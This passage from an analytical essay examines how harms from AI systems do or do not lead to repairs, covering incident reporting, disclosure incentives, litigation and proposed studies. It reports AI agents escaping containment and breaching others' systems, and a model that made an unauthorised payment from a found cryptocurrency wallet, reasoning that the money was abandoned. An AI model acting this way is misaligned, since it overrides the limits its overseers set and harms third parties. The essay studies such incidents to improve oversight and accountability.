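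Each explanation requires a different fix. If a database still listed the school as a military site, someone has to correct the entry, and a human analyst using it might have made the same mistake. If officers ignored warnings, the approval procedure has to change. If the model summarised good intelligence badly, Anthropic or Palantir has to fix the software. The causes could also have combined. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people can work at once, but that pace still leaves less time to notice an outdated entry.

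An investigator would need the intelligence file as it stood that day, whatever the software proposed, any questions put to Claude and its answers, the warnings, and a record of how long the approving officer spent on the target. The armed forces would hold most of this, and much of it is presumably secret. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Amodei may well have been telling the truth in June, which is itself a problem, because a developer cannot learn from a harm if it never finds out whether its model was involved. The families are unlikely to get the records through an American court, because such courts would rarely hear a claim by foreign civilians over a wartime strike.

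### What learning from harm requires

A harm leads to improvements in a later system only if someone notices it and tells people who can act on it. Records must show the cause, and a person or body must have the power to judge them and demand a change. The developer must then make a repair, and someone must check that it works. Each step depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If detection, disclosure, adequate records, a competent judgement and a verified repair each happen 80% of the time, given the earlier steps, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If only detection drops, to 10%, the chance falls to about 4%, and courts that always judged competently would raise it only to about 5%.

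Incident-reporting systems are meant to help with the early steps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine existing systems and identifies seven choices that designers of a new one must make: what the system is for, who reports to whom, which kinds of incident count, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether people can report anonymously, and what happens after a report. OpenAI's procedure answers some of these questions well, since it covers misbehaviour that harmed nobody and ends in publication. But reporting is voluntary and the company decides what qualifies, so the procedure depends on OpenAI's continued willingness to use it.

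A report's contents also determine what people can learn from it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the escaped agents, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), contains a short AI-generated summary based on news coverage. Researchers could use such entries, with care, to count incidents, but the entries would not help engineers fix the problems.

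*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what records developers and deployers should keep for investigators. For agents, those records include their written reasoning and their use of tools such as web browsers. One of OpenAI's reports shows why the reasoning is useful. During a test in June, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that it had found online. Forlini quotes its reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". This suggests that the model had considered permission and found a reason to go ahead without it, so adding a rule about permission might not help much. An engineer who saw only the payment might conclude that the model needed such a rule. Written reasoning does not always reflect what drives a model, but it gives investigators a hypothesis to test.

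The last step, checking whether the repair worked, gets the least attention. Raji and Buolamwini could check because they still had the photographs. None of the chatbot lawsuits has yet led to a public before-and-after test of the product, although a tester could run the same simulated conversations through each version of ChatGPT and have clinicians grade the replies.

### Fear of lawsuits as a reason to keep quiet

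Ramakrishnan worries that liability makes developers reluctant to investigate. Once a company does know about a harm, it may also be reluctant to tell anyone. Suppose disclosure would lead to claims costing *D*. If the company stays silent, there is a probability *r* that the truth comes out anyway, and it then pays the same claims plus a penalty *F* for hiding them. Silence costs *r*(*D* + *F*) on average, so a company that cares only about money will disclose if

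*r* × (*D* + *F*) > *D*

which is the same as

*F* > *D* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

If the claims would cost $10m and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $40m to make disclosure the cheaper choice. If the penalty were $1m, the most that California's frontier law allows for one violation, the company would disclose only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 91%.

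Companies vary in what they disclose. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that employers in New York City had paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them. OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki incident. It said it had put the incident in the wrong category, which is at least plausible. It later published 19 embarrassing incidents while families were suing it over deaths, which suggests that fear of lawsuits does not dictate what it discloses.

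That last point is weaker than it seems, however. Most of the organisations affected by the agents had suffered little damage, so *D* was small, and *r* was high because reporters and outside researchers were looking for more after the Hugging Face breach. Disclosure therefore risked little in these cases. It would be more impressive if a chatbot company volunteered an internal study showing that its product had made suicidal users worse, but the formula predicts that the company would not disclose it.

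Lawsuits can also reveal hidden facts, as Mobley's did when the judge ordered Workday to identify customers. But a settlement can keep other facts private. Garcia settled before a jury could hear evidence about how the chatbot's designers made their decisions. She had every right to settle, but other developers could have learned from that evidence.

To avoid discouraging repairs, federal courts in the United States generally bar plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent or the product was defective. California's courts apply their version of this rule to negligence claims but not to strict product liability claims. In a case like the Raines', which includes both kinds of claim, a jury might therefore hear about OpenAI's parental controls. That risk has evidently not stopped companies from adding such controls.

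Aviation goes further by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash from suits for damages, although families can still use the underlying facts. AI could have a similar independent investigator, with full access and an opinion about blame that stays out of court. Removing liability entirely would be a mistake, since companies would have less reason to prevent harm. It would be better to deter concealment with penalties that grow with the harm, and to make it easier to discover by protecting employees who report it. Any company whose system breaks into someone else's should also have to tell the victim directly within days.

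### What data would settle the question

To test the effect of exposure by audit, researchers could run an improved version of the *Gender Shades* comparison on hiring tools. They would test many companies' tools on the same day and tell every company its results in private. They would then randomly choose which companies to name immediately and which to name six months later. Just before naming the second group, they would retest all the tools, using new CVs and some jobs that the first test had not covered. Because the private warning gives every company a chance to repair its tool, the difference between the groups would measure the effect of publicity. The additional jobs would show whether repairs worked beyond the jobs in the first test. If 60% of the named companies and 30% of the others made a real repair, about 40 companies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the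 difference.

Researchers cannot randomly choose which AI companies get sued, but American federal courts often assign judges at random, and some judges dismiss more cases than others. A study could therefore compare the products of companies whose judges dismiss many cases with those of companies whose judges dismiss few. This would take several hundred suits against AI companies, more than exist today. In the meantime, an independent laboratory could run a fixed set of risky conversations through every major chatbot each month and keep the results. If a company loses an important ruling and its chatbot improves faster than its competitors' over the following months, the ruling probably contributed. If all the chatbots improve together, the suit may have prompted changes across the industry or had no effect, and researchers would need the companies' internal records to tell which.

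The most useful figure for agents would be the number of serious incidents per million runs, estimated by searching a random sample of old and new records with the same tools. OpenAI already has the records and the search software, and could let an outside evaluator choose the sample. Comparing runs from before and after each repair would show whether incidents had become rarer or OpenAI had only become better at finding them.
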